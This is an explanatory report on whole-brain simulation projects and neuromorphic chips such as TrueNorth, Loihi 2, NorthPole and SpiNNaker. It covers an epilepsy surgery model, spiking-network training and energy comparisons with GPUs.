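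Some of the software has lasted. In May 2026 the organisation that publishes a standard test suite for computer processors added NEST, the simulator used for the K computer run, to its 52 benchmark programs. EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* quotes Markus Diesmann as saying that without support from the Human Brain Project, among others, NEST "would not be where it is today". But NEST is some three decades old, and SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS also predate the project. Much of the money for these tools went on turning them into dependable services. Research grants often fund that work poorly, so the project made a real contribution, though it did not invent the tools.

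### Virtual brains for epilepsy surgery

The output closest to ordinary medicine is the Virtual Epileptic Patient, a personalised model for people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Surgeons can sometimes stop the seizures by finding and removing the tissue where they begin. According to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, about 40% of these patients still have seizures after surgery.

The model is built from two kinds of MRI scan, which show the patient's anatomy and the main nerve-fibre routes between brain regions. Each region becomes a node in a network, with equations that can produce seizure-like activity. Doctors also record real seizures through electrodes in the patient's brain. A statistical method then searches for the model settings that best explain the recordings, and these settings indicate which regions are likely to start the seizures.

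Early evidence came from patients who had already had surgery. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that in patients whose operations had failed, an average of 41% of the regions the model identified counted as false positives. The researchers suspect that some of these regions were causing seizures and that surgeons had left them in place. If so, the model is more useful than its error rate suggests, but past cases can't establish this.

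A trial called EPINOV is designed to test whether the model improves surgery. It randomly assigns 356 patients to surgery planned with or without the model, and the doctors know which group each patient is in, according to the trial listing in Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software VEP*. EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to finish in late 2026, with data analysis to follow, so there are no results yet. Even if the results are good, the commercial version needs its own clinical validation before hospitals can adopt it.

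### Was it premature, or worth the money?

The main argument that the simulation goal was premature is that too much data was missing. In 2013 nobody had a connectome of even an adult fly, and Blue Brain's experience with inhibitory neurons shows how a model can go wrong without such maps. The cost of the missing data may also be falling fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a mouse connectome by hand would cost \$7 to 21 billion on top of imaging. Schons now thinks newer methods could map the whole mouse brain in about five years for \$100 million. He may be too optimistic, but even at several times that price, a project that waited would have had to guess far less.

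Computing speed was also a problem, at least for studying learning. Pipa and colleagues say that supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of a large network at cellular detail. At five minutes per second, a day of experience would take 300 days to simulate. Even with the correct wiring and plasticity rules, researchers could hardly have watched a simulated brain learn within a ten-year programme.

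Defenders of the project can answer that somebody has to build the tools before the data arrive, and that trying to assemble a model shows which measurements are missing. They can also point to its scale, with more than 500 scientists, 155 institutions and over 3,000 publications. Pipa and colleagues compare it to particle physics, where breakthroughs depended on large shared facilities such as CERN. The cost was not enormous either. Schons estimates that the world spent about \$8 billion on basic neuroscience in ten years, so the Human Brain Project cost roughly 8% as much.

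The official evaluation supports this second reading, but its independence is limited. The Commission funded the project and chose the panel, whose members had taken part in earlier reviews of it. The interviews it lists were with people inside the consortium. These ties make the evaluation's praise somewhat less credible and its criticisms more so.

On this evidence, the goal of emulation was premature, and the tools are a good argument for funding shared infrastructure and calling it that. Whether they justify €607 million depends on what ordinary grants would have produced with the same money, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of that. The price hardly matters to the question of general AI. Two decades of well-funded work produced better models of brain tissue, but no series of results in which those models handled a growing range of tasks.

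### From building brains to fitting them

The epilepsy model belongs to a different modelling tradition from Blue Brain. Markram's team measured the parts, assembled them and observed how the whole behaved, whereas a fitted model like the epilepsy one starts from recordings of the whole.

This approach is much easier to apply to living people. In November 2026, researchers published region-level models fitted to the brain scans of 6,986 people. Such a model sits around levels 2 and 3 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. If it divided a human brain into 200 regions, each would represent an average of 430 million neurons. A large sample can help researchers study how brains differ between people, but it does not make any one model more detailed.

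Other groups are using the method behind large language models, training big neural networks on as much brain data as they can collect. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that such "foundation models" will keep improving as the data grow. Meta, Neuralink and Stanford University each released or began building one in 2026, and Stanford plans to create a digital twin of the human brain.

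Neuroscientists disagree about what they would learn from a successful model. In November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and Patrick Mineault, whose review of the fly demonstrations was mentioned earlier. They discussed whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body.

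There is a reasonable case that prediction helps, because researchers can run experiments on a model that would be impossible in an animal, then check the most interesting results in the laboratory. The fitted mouse model also succeeded with new kinds of image, which would be surprising if it had captured nothing about how the visual cortex works.

The objection is that a network can make the right predictions for the wrong reasons, and the disagreement among the fly-vision networks shows this risk is real. A model that keeps correctly predicting what happens when experimenters silence or stimulate cells explains something, even if nobody can summarise its workings in a few equations. A high score on recordings made without such interventions is much weaker evidence that a model explains anything.

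### Why a digital twin is not an emulation

In medicine, a "digital twin" usually means a model built from one patient's data for a particular purpose, such as locating the source of seizures. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains* (2026) uses the term in a stronger sense, for a recreation of a single brain that could learn, adapt and respond like the original. Existing models are digital twins only in the medical sense.

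A fitted model can match the recordings without having the right internal causes, which an emulation needs. Region-level models also contain no individual neurons or synapses, so they don't meet even the minimum requirements set by Zanichelli and colleagues. A person's memories presumably depend on details of wiring and synaptic strength that MRI scans of this kind cannot resolve, however many are taken, so two people with different memories could have nearly the same twin.

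A fitted twin also does not necessarily have general intelligence just because the brain it copies does. The argument for emulation requires a close enough copy, so it may not hold for a model that matches only some recordings. A large network trained on brain data might still be able to reason or learn new tasks, but it would then be a trained AI system with an unusual source of data, and people would have to test its abilities as they would test any other system's.

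## How neurosynaptic chips work and how they perform in tests

Neurosynaptic chips borrow the brain's layout, above all its placing of memory beside processing, without trying to reproduce any particular brain.

### Why moving data costs energy

A chip sends a bit by charging a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy to charge. Fetching a number from a separate memory chip therefore often takes far more energy than doing arithmetic with it.

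Neural networks make this problem worse because they store so many weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. In a language model with 3 billion weights of 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.5 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, a GPU has to read nearly all of them from its memory chips, and it has to read them again for the next token. If the GPU serves 64 users at once, each reading yields 64 tokens, which saves a lot of energy per token but makes each user wait longer. *SHIP*, by Bitar, Vayalapra and colleagues, identifies the same memory traffic as the bottleneck when GPUs run language models.

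A neurosynaptic core stores its weights in a small memory beside the circuits that use them. The weights stay there, and only the neurons' outputs travel, as spikes. A neuron that doesn't fire sends nothing, so a network with little activity moves very little data.

### One spike's path through TrueNorth

IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 has 4,096 cores. Each core has 256 input lines, 256 neurons and 65,536 synapses, one for each pairing of an input line with a neuron. The whole chip therefore has about a million neurons and 268 million synapses, though IBM usually gives the synapse count as 256 million. The neurons are point neurons that update once per tick, normally a millisecond. *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (Esser, Merolla and colleagues, 2016) gives enough detail to follow a single spike.

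1. The spike arrives at a core on one of the 256 input lines. Each line has a type, numbered 1 to 4.
2. The line crosses all 256 neurons in the grid. At each crossing a synapse is switched on or off, and the spike affects only the neurons where it is on.
3. Each of those neurons looks up the line's type in its own table of four strengths, which can range from −255 to 255, and adds the result to its voltage $V$.
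4. The neuron also adds a fixed leak $L$. With $x_i$ equal to 1 for each line that carries a spike and 0 for the rest, and $w_i$ for the strength of each synapse, the whole update is

$$V(t+1) = V(t) + \sum_i x_i(t)\,w_i + L.$$

5. If $V$ has reached the threshold, the neuron fires and resets. A router carries the new spike to one input line on one core, which can be anywhere in the system, and the process starts again.

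Suppose a neuron's voltage starts at 0, with a threshold of 1 and a leak of −2. Spikes arrive through four synapses of strength +1 and one of strength −1. The voltage becomes $0 + 4 - 1 - 2 = 1$, so the neuron fires. With one fewer positive spike, the voltage would reach only 0 and the neuron would not fire.

This design saves memory, since each synapse needs only one bit of its own. The grids of the whole chip take up about 34 megabytes. But the layout is rigid, because a neuron can have at most 256 inputs and can send its output to only one core. To reach several cores, programmers have to set up duplicate neurons that compute the same thing.

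### SyNAPSE and the power figures

DARPA paid for TrueNorth through its SyNAPSE programme (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics). Science News' *Brain-inspired computer chip mimics 1 million neurons* puts the funding at $53.5 million. HRL Laboratories led a separate project under the same programme, according to Scientific American's *Integrating Left Brain and Right, on a Computer*. DARPA wanted a processor with a million neurons. Modha (2014), in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, recalls that IBM had promised only 1,024 cores but decided in November 2011 to build four times as many.

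Despite the "plastic" in the name, TrueNorth's synapses keep whatever settings a programmer loads and do not learn. IBM had shown two prototype cores in 2011, one of which had 65,536 synapses that could learn, according to Popular Science's *New Computer Chip Modeled on a Living Brain Can Learn and Remember*. When Modha announced TrueNorth, he wrote, "we have not built the brain, or any brain", and listed plasticity as something still to be added.

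The chip used very little power. *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface*, the paper that introduced it, reports 63 milliwatts while the chip detected objects in video. Modha gives 70 milliwatts and 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt. An operation is the effect of one spike at one synapse, and each uses about 22 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The brain runs on 20 watts and, at the $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ synaptic events a second estimated earlier, handles about 370 times as many events per watt as the chip.

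*Real-Time Scalable Cortical Computing at 46 Giga-Synaptic OPS/Watt* (Cassidy, Alvarez-Icaza and colleagues, 2014) has a much larger number in its full title, which claims a reduction in energy of about 100,000 times. The comparison was with software that simulated the same spiking networks on conventional computers. This is a fair measure for a neuroscientist who wants to simulate spiking neurons, but it is of little use to someone who wants to recognise objects in a video, because a conventional computer could do that without simulating any spikes.

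### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and had helped to develop convolutional networks (which scan an image with many small filters), criticized TrueNorth within days. He thought IBM's video demonstration was too easy to impress specialists in computer vision. He accepted that special chips for neural networks could be useful but doubted that they should use spiking neurons. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski defended TrueNorth by comparing it to the first transistor. He expected that it would need many generations to become competitive, but that it would then fit into phones in a way that GPUs never would.

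LeCun's case was mainly about accuracy. *Machine Learning As a Fashion Industry (2015)*, a blog post about one of his talks, reports him saying that spiking approaches such as TrueNorth had not beaten any standard benchmark. The blogger replied that convolutional networks had also gone two decades without beating any. That is a reasonable argument for continuing the research, but not for expecting spiking approaches to eventually outperform the alternatives.

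LeCun also objected to copying the brain in general. *L'apprentissage Profond* (LeCun, 2016), the slides for his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, compares it to the French engineer Clément Ader's attempt to build an aircraft shaped like a bat. LeCun recommended taking inspiration from the brain instead, which leaves open what to take from it.

### How to train a network of spikes

A chip like TrueNorth could compete on benchmarks only if someone found good settings for its synapses. IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* explains that programmers often worked out the layout of a spiking network in advance for each task. Other neural networks learn their weights by gradient descent, in which a program measures the network's error, calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect it, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the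 error.

This calculation doesn't work for spiking neurons. If a neuron is below its threshold, a tiny change in a weight leaves it silent, so the calculated effect on the error is zero. At the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1, so the slope is infinite. The program can't use either value to decide which way to adjust the weight.

Esser and colleagues got around this by substituting an invented slope. Write $r$ for a neuron's total input measured from its threshold, and $y$ for its output, which is 1 if $r \geq 0$ and 0 otherwise. During training, the program uses the real output but calculates as if

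$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial r} \approx \max(0,\ 1 - |r|).$$

A silent neuron with $r = -0.3$ then has a slope of 0.7, which indicates that slightly stronger inputs would help it fire. One with $r = -2$ has a slope of zero, so the program does not adjust it. Researchers now call this kind of substitute a surrogate gradient, and using one has become a standard way to train spiking networks.

The weights need a similar method because, in this scheme, they can only be −1, 0 or 1, which is too coarse for small adjustments. The program keeps a precise hidden value for each weight and adjusts that instead. When the hidden value rises to 0.6, the weight switches from 0 to 1, and it switches back only when the hidden value falls to 0.4. This gap stops weights from switching rapidly back and forth. The program also penalises activity, so that the finished network sends fewer spikes and uses less energy.

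The other common method, conversion, is to train an ordinary network and then replace each of its neurons with a spiking one whose firing rate represents the original neuron's output. An output of 0.37 becomes 37 spikes in 100 time steps. With only 10 steps, the nearest available value is 0.4. Higher precision therefore requires more time steps and more spikes, and each spike uses energy. Esser and colleagues considered coding values as spike counts but got better accuracy for a given amount of energy when each neuron fired at most once per image.

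Both methods normally depend on conventional hardware. Esser and colleagues did all their training on GPUs and loaded only the finished networks onto TrueNorth.

### What TrueNorth achieved on standard tests

Esser and colleagues tested their networks on eight collections of images and sounds, five of which appear below. They measured speed and power for networks that fit on one chip and simulated larger networks that would need up to eight chips. The "best rival" is the most accurate conventional method they found that, like theirs, was trained without adding altered copies of the examples.

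| Task | Best rival | TrueNorth, one chip | TrueNorth, simulated chips | Speed of one chip (per second) | Power of one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 91.7% | 83.4% | 89.3% | 1,249 | 204 mW |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 65.4% | 55.6% | 65.5% | 1,526 | 208 mW |
| House numbers | 98.1% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 2,526 | 257 mW |
| German traffic signs | 99.5% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 1,615 | 201 mW |
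| Speech sounds | 83.3% | 79.2% | 82.0% | 2,610 | 143 mW |

On CIFAR-10, one chip used 0.16 millijoules per image. It drew more than the usual 70 milliwatts, partly because it ran faster than 1,000 ticks a second. The chip did best at detecting whether someone was speaking. It scored 95.4% on that task, compared with 95.0% for its rival, while drawing 26 milliwatts and using about a tenth of its cores.

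These results answer much of LeCun's complaint about accuracy, though a single chip made twice as many errors as the best rival on CIFAR-10. The question of energy remains open because the results table gives no power figures for the other methods. The chip's power measurements leave out the sensors, communication with the chip, and the first stage of processing, which turns an image into spikes.

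IBM got these results with convolutional networks trained by gradient descent, the approach LeCun had championed, which also supports him in one respect. The chip's contribution was to run those networks using little energy.

### Loihi and a real wiring diagram

Intel introduced Loihi, a chip with about 130,000 neurons, in late 2017. Unlike TrueNorth, it can change the strength of its synapses while it runs, following rules that a programmer chooses. Loihi 2 followed in 2021. It has up to a million neurons, and its spikes can carry a number as well as a signal to fire.

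In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran the fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues on Loihi 2. They merged the model's 50 million synapses into 15 million connections and spread its 140,000 neurons over 12 chips. Each chip held fewer than 12,000 neurons, about 1% of the advertised maximum. Each core has little memory, and some fly neurons receive as many as 10,356 connections, so the connections fill the memory long before a chip reaches its maximum number of neurons. The problem would have been much worse on TrueNorth, which allows only 256 inputs per neuron.

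The team had to round the model's numbers and cap its strongest weights to fit it onto the hardware. They then checked the firing rates against reference simulations of the sugar experiment described earlier. Wang and colleagues report that Loihi 2 ran the model orders of magnitude faster than simulators on conventional hardware, and that the advantage was bigger when activity was sparser.

This is one of the better arguments for spiking hardware, because real brains have irregular wiring and sparse activity, which GPUs handle poorly. The hardware lets people who study brains run the model faster, but the model has the same abilities and fixed synapses as it does on a laptop.

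### NorthPole drops the spikes

IBM changed what it took from the brain when it designed NorthPole, TrueNorth's successor. Modha (2023), in *NorthPole*, dates the idea to May 2015 and says the main aim was to make the hardware much cheaper. In the brain, each neuron has its own fixed set of synapses. That suits tissue, which can support huge numbers of slow neurons, but it wastes silicon, which is better at reusing a few fast circuits. NorthPole therefore stores each weight once and sends it across the chip to the circuits that need it.

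IBM unveiled NorthPole in October 2023. It has 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory, all of it on the chip. Its circuits don't use spikes but multiply and add numbers of 8, 4 or 2 bits on a fixed schedule, so they never have to wait for data. NorthPole can run trained networks but cannot train them. The Next Platform, a trade publication, thought it had more in common with other companies' AI processors than with TrueNorth.

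*Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, IBM's paper on NorthPole, compares the chip with a GPU made with similar 12-nanometre technology. On ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images, NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule. According to The Next Platform, the advantage falls to five times against Nvidia's H100, a newer GPU made with 4-nanometre technology. The first comparison isolates the effect of the design, while the second is closer to the choice a buyer would have faced in 2023. Even the smaller advantage is impressive for a chip made with older technology.

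Comparing chips by images per joule can also mislead when the images differ. *Breakthrough edge AI inference performance using NorthPole in 3U VPX form factor* (Modha, 2024) reports 611 images per joule for NorthPole on ResNet-50, a tenth of TrueNorth's 6,109 on CIFAR-10. But the ResNet-50 test used images with 49 times as many pixels and a much larger network. On the same networks, NorthPole was about 4,000 times faster than TrueNorth, according to IBM figures reported by The Next Platform.

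IBM's later results therefore support both sides of the 2014 argument. LeCun was right to doubt spikes, at least for this purpose, since IBM gave them up, but Modha was right that keeping memory beside processing would save a great deal of energy. That idea has since spread well beyond brain-inspired hardware. For example, NVIDIA describes an accelerator for language models, the LPU, that keeps its working data in 500 megabytes of on-chip memory.

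### Language models

NorthPole's low memory traffic makes it well suited to language models, though IBM did not design it for them. Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards in one server (*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, 2024). Each of the model's 14 main layers had its own card, and the output layer took two. Only a small set of numbers had to pass from one card to the next. The server produced 28,356 tokens a second for 28 users, with less than a millisecond between tokens for each user. On a test of writing Python code, the compressed model scored 0.292, against 0.300 for the original on a GPU.

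In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) ran a larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3, which needed 84 cards in six servers. The system produced a token every 2.8 milliseconds for each of 28 users. Compressing the model reduced its accuracy, so the team trained it further for up to two weeks on eight H100 GPUs to recover the loss. The resulting model averaged 56.8 over 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original.

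Memory is the main limit on this approach because the cards must hold both the weights and a record of each user's conversation. With 28 users, each conversation can have at most 2,048 tokens, and doubling that length halves the number of users to 14.

Loihi 2 has run much smaller language models. In 2025 a team that included Intel researchers adapted one with 370 million parameters, using a design that avoids the usual large matrix multiplications. They reported up to three times the speed and half the energy use of comparable models on a small GPU meant for portable devices. The model was trained on ordinary GPUs.

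SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2025, goes further by turning a language model's internal signals into spikes. Its two versions have 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The team started from an existing open model and trained it further on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. About 69% of the possible spikes in the smaller model did not occur, which would save energy on a chip that skips silent neurons. But the team calculated the savings from the number of operations and did not measure them on a neuromorphic chip. SpikingBrain is therefore good evidence that a large language model can work with spikes, but much weaker evidence that using them is worthwhile.

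### One energy comparison with several answers

Appuswamy and colleagues ran the same 3-billion-parameter model on NorthPole and on several GPUs, which makes it possible to calculate the energy per token. A NorthPole card draws 42 watts and produces 1,772 tokens a second, so each token takes

$$\frac{42\ \text{W}}{1{,}772\ \text{tokens/s}} \approx 0.024\ \text{joules, or 24 millijoules (mJ).}$$

| Card | Users served at once | Time between tokens | Energy per token | Multiple of NorthPole |
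|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 28 | 1.0 ms | 24 mJ | 1 |
| H100 | 1 | 2.5 ms | 1,724 mJ | 73 |
| H100 | 16 | 4.8 ms | 209 mJ | 8.8 |
| A100 | 64 | 20.1 ms | 125 mJ | 5.3 |
| L4 | 64 | 46.3 ms | 52 mJ | 2.2 |

NorthPole's advantage ranges from 2 to 73 times, depending on the GPU and the number of users. The paper's abstract leads with the largest figure, which compares the cards at the shortest delay a GPU achieved. That comparison is right for someone who needs answers as fast as possible, but a company that processes documents overnight would care more about the last row.

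Three other choices affect the result:

- The team could not measure how GPU power varied with the number of users, so they assumed the same power throughout. An H100 that serves one user probably draws less than the assumed 700 watts, which would make the figure of 73 too high.
- NorthPole did its arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, while the GPUs used 16 bits for part of the work because suitable 4-bit software was not available. The team attributes most of NorthPole's advantage to its memory.
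- The calculation covers only the cards. Modha, in *About Me*, gives 500,000 tokens a second and 30 kilowatts for a full rack running the same size of model, or 60 mJ per token. The servers around the cards therefore more than double the energy. GPUs need servers too, so a fair comparison would include them on both sides.

The result also depends heavily on the model. The 8-billion-parameter version used about 1 joule per token, 17 times as much as the smaller one on the same kind of rack, although it has less than three times as many parameters. Idle hardware is probably part of the reason. Each user's next token can be in only one stage of the chain of cards at a time, so with 28 users, at most 28 of the roughly 80 stages are active at once.

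NorthPole's schedule is fixed, so it gains little when many of a network's signals are zero, but on a spiking chip the share of zeros matters a great deal. An ordinary network does one multiply-add operation per connection for each image. If a spiking network processes the image over $T$ time steps, and a fraction $f$ of its neurons fire in each step, it does $fT$ additions per connection. With four steps and 10% of neurons firing, that is 0.4. At 30% it is 1.2, which is more operations than the ordinary network does, although each is simpler. A converted network that needs 100 steps would do 10 additions per connection even at 10%.

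Sparse activity can't reduce the chip's power use below its idle power. TrueNorth seems to have run close to this minimum in normal use. *TrueNorth*, a page in an online guide to neuromorphic hardware, lists 58 billion synaptic operations a second at 400 billion per watt, which implies 145 milliwatts. Modha's figures imply about 3.2 billion operations a second at 70 milliwatts. If the two sets of figures are comparable, 18 times as much activity only doubled the power, so reducing the activity of a quiet network would have saved very little. Operations per watt is therefore a poor measure, since the chip's result is almost nine times higher when it is busy.

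A large group of academic and industrial researchers published the NeuroBench benchmarks in 2025 to make such comparisons more consistent. One part scores algorithms independently of any chip, by their accuracy, memory use, sparsity and number of operations. Another part measures the speed and energy use of complete systems. Separating the two is sensible because a network that appears efficient in the first part saves energy only if the hardware can take advantage of its inactive neurons.

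By late 2026 none of these chips had displaced GPUs. The hardware guide lists TrueNorth as "end of life". IBM describes the NorthPole rack as a research prototype, and Modha reports more than 100 users. He left IBM in July 2026 and founded a startup the following month. His work at IBM had received more than $225 million in US government and other funding since 2008.

### Efficiency and new abilities

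TrueNorth could not do anything fundamentally new, because an ordinary computer could perform the same tasks, only more slowly or with more energy. Before the chip existed, IBM's team wrote a program called Compass that imitated it on conventional computers. Modha reports that the two matched spike for spike, which allowed the team to develop applications before the chips came back from the factory. NorthPole's language models were not meant to do anything fundamentally new either, since the engineers aimed to match the scores of the original models.

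Efficiency could still lead to new abilities indirectly. A robot or a hearing aid with a small battery can run a network that would otherwise need a data centre. A language model that produces a token every millisecond can finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner than a slower one, and some models give better answers when they reason for longer. In both cases the ability comes from the network, and the chip makes it practical to use.

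Learning on the chip would be a more direct route. Loihi's adjustable synapses can store what a system learns, but they don't supply a rule for learning one new skill after another.

For now, NorthPole's reliance on on-chip memory also makes the largest models hard to run. DeBole and colleagues calculate that an open 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI would need 440 cards in two racks. At that ratio, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 3,700 cards. They argue that much smaller models are enough for many business tasks. That may well be true, but it is an argument for cheaper specialised AI rather than for general AI.

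## What the largest neuromorphic machines have been used for

Since 2018, universities, companies and national laboratories have linked hundreds or thousands of neuromorphic chips into machines that can hold up to several billion model neurons. The networks that researchers have run on them and published are usually far smaller.

### The machines

| Machine | Location | Hardware | Neurons it could hold | Power |
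|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | University of Manchester | over 1 million cores | about 1 billion | about 60 kW (estimate) |
| SpiNNaker2 | TU Dresden | 35,000 chips, over 5 million cores | over 5 billion | 8 to 78 kW (estimate, chips only) |
| JUBIS | Jülich | 4,320 SpiNNaker2 chips, 656,640 cores | about 650 million | 1 to 10 kW (estimate, chips only) |
| BrainScaleS-1 | Heidelberg University | 384 analogue chips per wafer | about 200,000 per wafer | – |
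| Hala Point | Sandia National Laboratories | 1,152 Loihi 2 chips | 1.15 billion | up to 2.6 kW (Intel's figure) |
| Darwin Monkey | Zhejiang University | 960 Darwin 3 chips | over 2 billion (university's figure) | about 2 kW (university's figure) |

SpiNNaker has run in Manchester since 2018, according to heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*. Its small ARM cores simulate neurons in ordinary software, so the machine can run almost any neuron model. The successor chip, SpiNNaker 2, adds circuits for matrix multiplication. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) describes the largest machine built from it. BrainScaleS instead gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, whose voltage physically follows the neuron's equation.

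The SpiNNaker estimate scales up the energy that 12 boards used in a benchmark. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) gives measurements of one chip, asleep and at full load. The SpiNNaker2 estimates multiply these measurements by the number of chips.

Neuron counts need checking too. In 2025 SpiNNcloud, now called Sparxity, was to deliver Leipzig University a machine with as many cores as JUBIS. BeBeez's *SpiNNcloud to deploy world's largest neuromorphic supercomputer at Leipzig University* (2025) reports that it would simulate at least 10.5 billion neurons. But the chip's designers give a capacity of just over 150,000 neurons per chip, or about 650 million for the machine's 4,320 chips. The larger number fits the biggest machine the design allows, which has some 10 million cores with 1,000 neurons on each, so it may have been carried over from that machine by mistake.

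### What researchers have run on them

The best-documented use is simulating the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface, with a model of about 77,000 point neurons and 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the attempts to run this model faster. In 2018, SpiNNaker took 20 seconds to simulate one second of activity, while a cluster of conventional processors took 2.5 seconds. Better software brought SpiNNaker to real time a year later. By 2023, a single consumer graphics card ran the model almost four times faster than real time, using about an eighth of SpiNNaker's energy per synaptic event.

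The graphics card has an advantage in that comparison because it uses 5-nanometre technology, while SpiNNaker uses 130-nanometre technology. Senk and colleagues' projections suggest that SpiNNaker's design would do better if both used the same technology. That is a good reason to build newer neuromorphic chips, but anyone choosing a machine in 2023 had to choose from existing hardware.

BrainScaleS runs 10,000 times faster than real time, but so far only a scaled-down version of the cortical model fits on it. Researchers have used its successor, BrainScaleS-2, to emulate insect-inspired navigation circuits.

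Scholze and colleagues used a SpiNNaker2 chip to recognise hand gestures from a camera that records only changes in brightness. They trained the network of 7,859 neurons beforehand with conventional software. On the chip, it was right 92% of the time after one second of input, compared with 94% for the original software, which was given whole gestures lasting about six seconds. Letting each core slow down when few spikes arrived cut energy use by 28%. Scholze and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations of neuromorphic hardware still lag behind mainstream AI.

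Published work on Loihi 2 tends to use far fewer chips than Hala Point has. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), which simulates a worm's nervous system, cites the fly brain simulation mentioned earlier as a notable large-scale use of the chip. That simulation ran on 12 chips, about 1% of Hala Point's total.

When Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey in August 2025, it said the machine had run a DeepSeek language model and preliminary simulations of worm, zebrafish, mouse and macaque brains. Most of the connections in the mouse and macaque simulations must have come from rules or guesses, as in the mammal models described earlier.

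### A fly brain on twelve chips

The fly brain is the best test so far of whether neuromorphic hardware can handle the wiring of a real brain. The main obstacle is that each Loihi 2 core has only 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses. This memory is hard to use well because a few neurons have far more connections than the rest. If every core gets the same number of neurons, that number has to be small enough that the cores with the most connected neurons don't run out of memory, which leaves most of the other cores nearly empty.

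Wang and colleagues at Sandia wrote a program that fills one core until it reaches a limit on neurons, incoming connections or outgoing connections, then moves on to the next. They also tried two ways of compressing the connections.

- In the first, a neuron sends one message to each core, and the core passes it on to all the targets there. The network needed 20 chips, and the team still had to limit the most connected neurons to 4,096 inputs.
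- The second method relies on many of a neuron's inputs having the same weight. If 500 neurons each affect a target with a weight of 1, the core stores that entry once and all 500 share it. The most entries that any neuron needed fell from 10,356 to 165, and the whole network fitted on 12 chips.

The second method requires more messages. It also works only if the weights are fixed, because changing a shared entry would change the connection from every neuron that uses it. The version that fits on 12 chips therefore can't learn by adjusting individual synapses.

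The team measured how long it took to simulate one second of activity on Loihi 2 and in Brian 2, a widely used simulator for conventional computers. They ran the sugar experiment described earlier, then made all the neurons fire at various average rates.

| Activity | Brian 2 | Loihi 2 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar experiment, 0.3% of neurons active | 4.42 s | 0.054 s | 82 times |
| All neurons, 0.5 spikes a second | 10.1 s | 0.19 s | 54 times |
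| All neurons, 5 spikes a second | 10.7 s | 0.95 s | 11 times |
| All neurons, 10 spikes a second | 11.5 s | 1.75 s | 6.6 times |
| All neurons, 40 spikes a second | 14.0 s | 5.79 s | 2.4 times |

These runs used time steps of 0.1 milliseconds. With steps of 1 millisecond, the sugar experiment ran 356 times faster on Loihi 2 than in Brian 2. That advantage shrinks as activity rises because Loihi 2 has to deliver more spikes, while Brian 2 takes nearly as long for a quiet network as for a busy one. The team did not time the model on a GPU, which would have been harder to beat, judging by the cortical benchmark.

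Over ten runs, most neurons fired at about the same average rate on the chips as in Brian 2, but one group fired somewhat too often and another, among the most active, fired too rarely. The first error came from capping the strongest weights, which affected only 1,091 of the 15 million connections. The second came from using a simpler way to feed in the sugar signal. A conventional simulation with the same two changes produced the same errors, which is good evidence that the chips were running the intended model.

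### A larger fly network on one chip

In *FPGAFly* (October 2026), Ye put a bigger network on a single field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a general-purpose chip with circuits that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The network, taken from the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections.

Memory was again the main problem. The neurons' voltages and other changing values would have taken 6.83 megabits in the usual format, but the chip has only 6.27. Ye shortened each neuron's record from 41 bits to 24, partly by using codes the model otherwise never needs. The connections are stored in ordinary memory beside the chip. When a neuron fires, the design queues one short record and looks up the targets only when the spike is due to arrive. This limits the queue to 1.3 megabytes, instead of the 195 it would need with a record for every synapse.

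In 2,000 tests with images of handwritten digits, the chip took 87 milliseconds on average, and never more than 93, to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity. Very bright images could make it run slower than real time, taking as much as 117 milliseconds. The shorter format changed the timing of many spikes, and only 42% matched the full-precision version exactly, but the overall activity stayed very similar.

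A separately trained program identified the digits from the activity of 554 neurons and got 87% right. Simple classifiers do at least as well on the original images, so the result is not evidence that the fly's wiring has a new ability.

The two experiments used different flies and different inputs, so their speeds aren't directly comparable. Even so, they show that a fly-sized network can run in real time without a purpose-built neuromorphic chip. Loihi 2 is much faster when few neurons fire, which is useful for repeating an experiment thousands of times. One FPGA may be enough to connect the network to a robot in real time, at least if activity stays moderate. Neither paper reports power measurements, so we can't tell from them which approach uses less energy.

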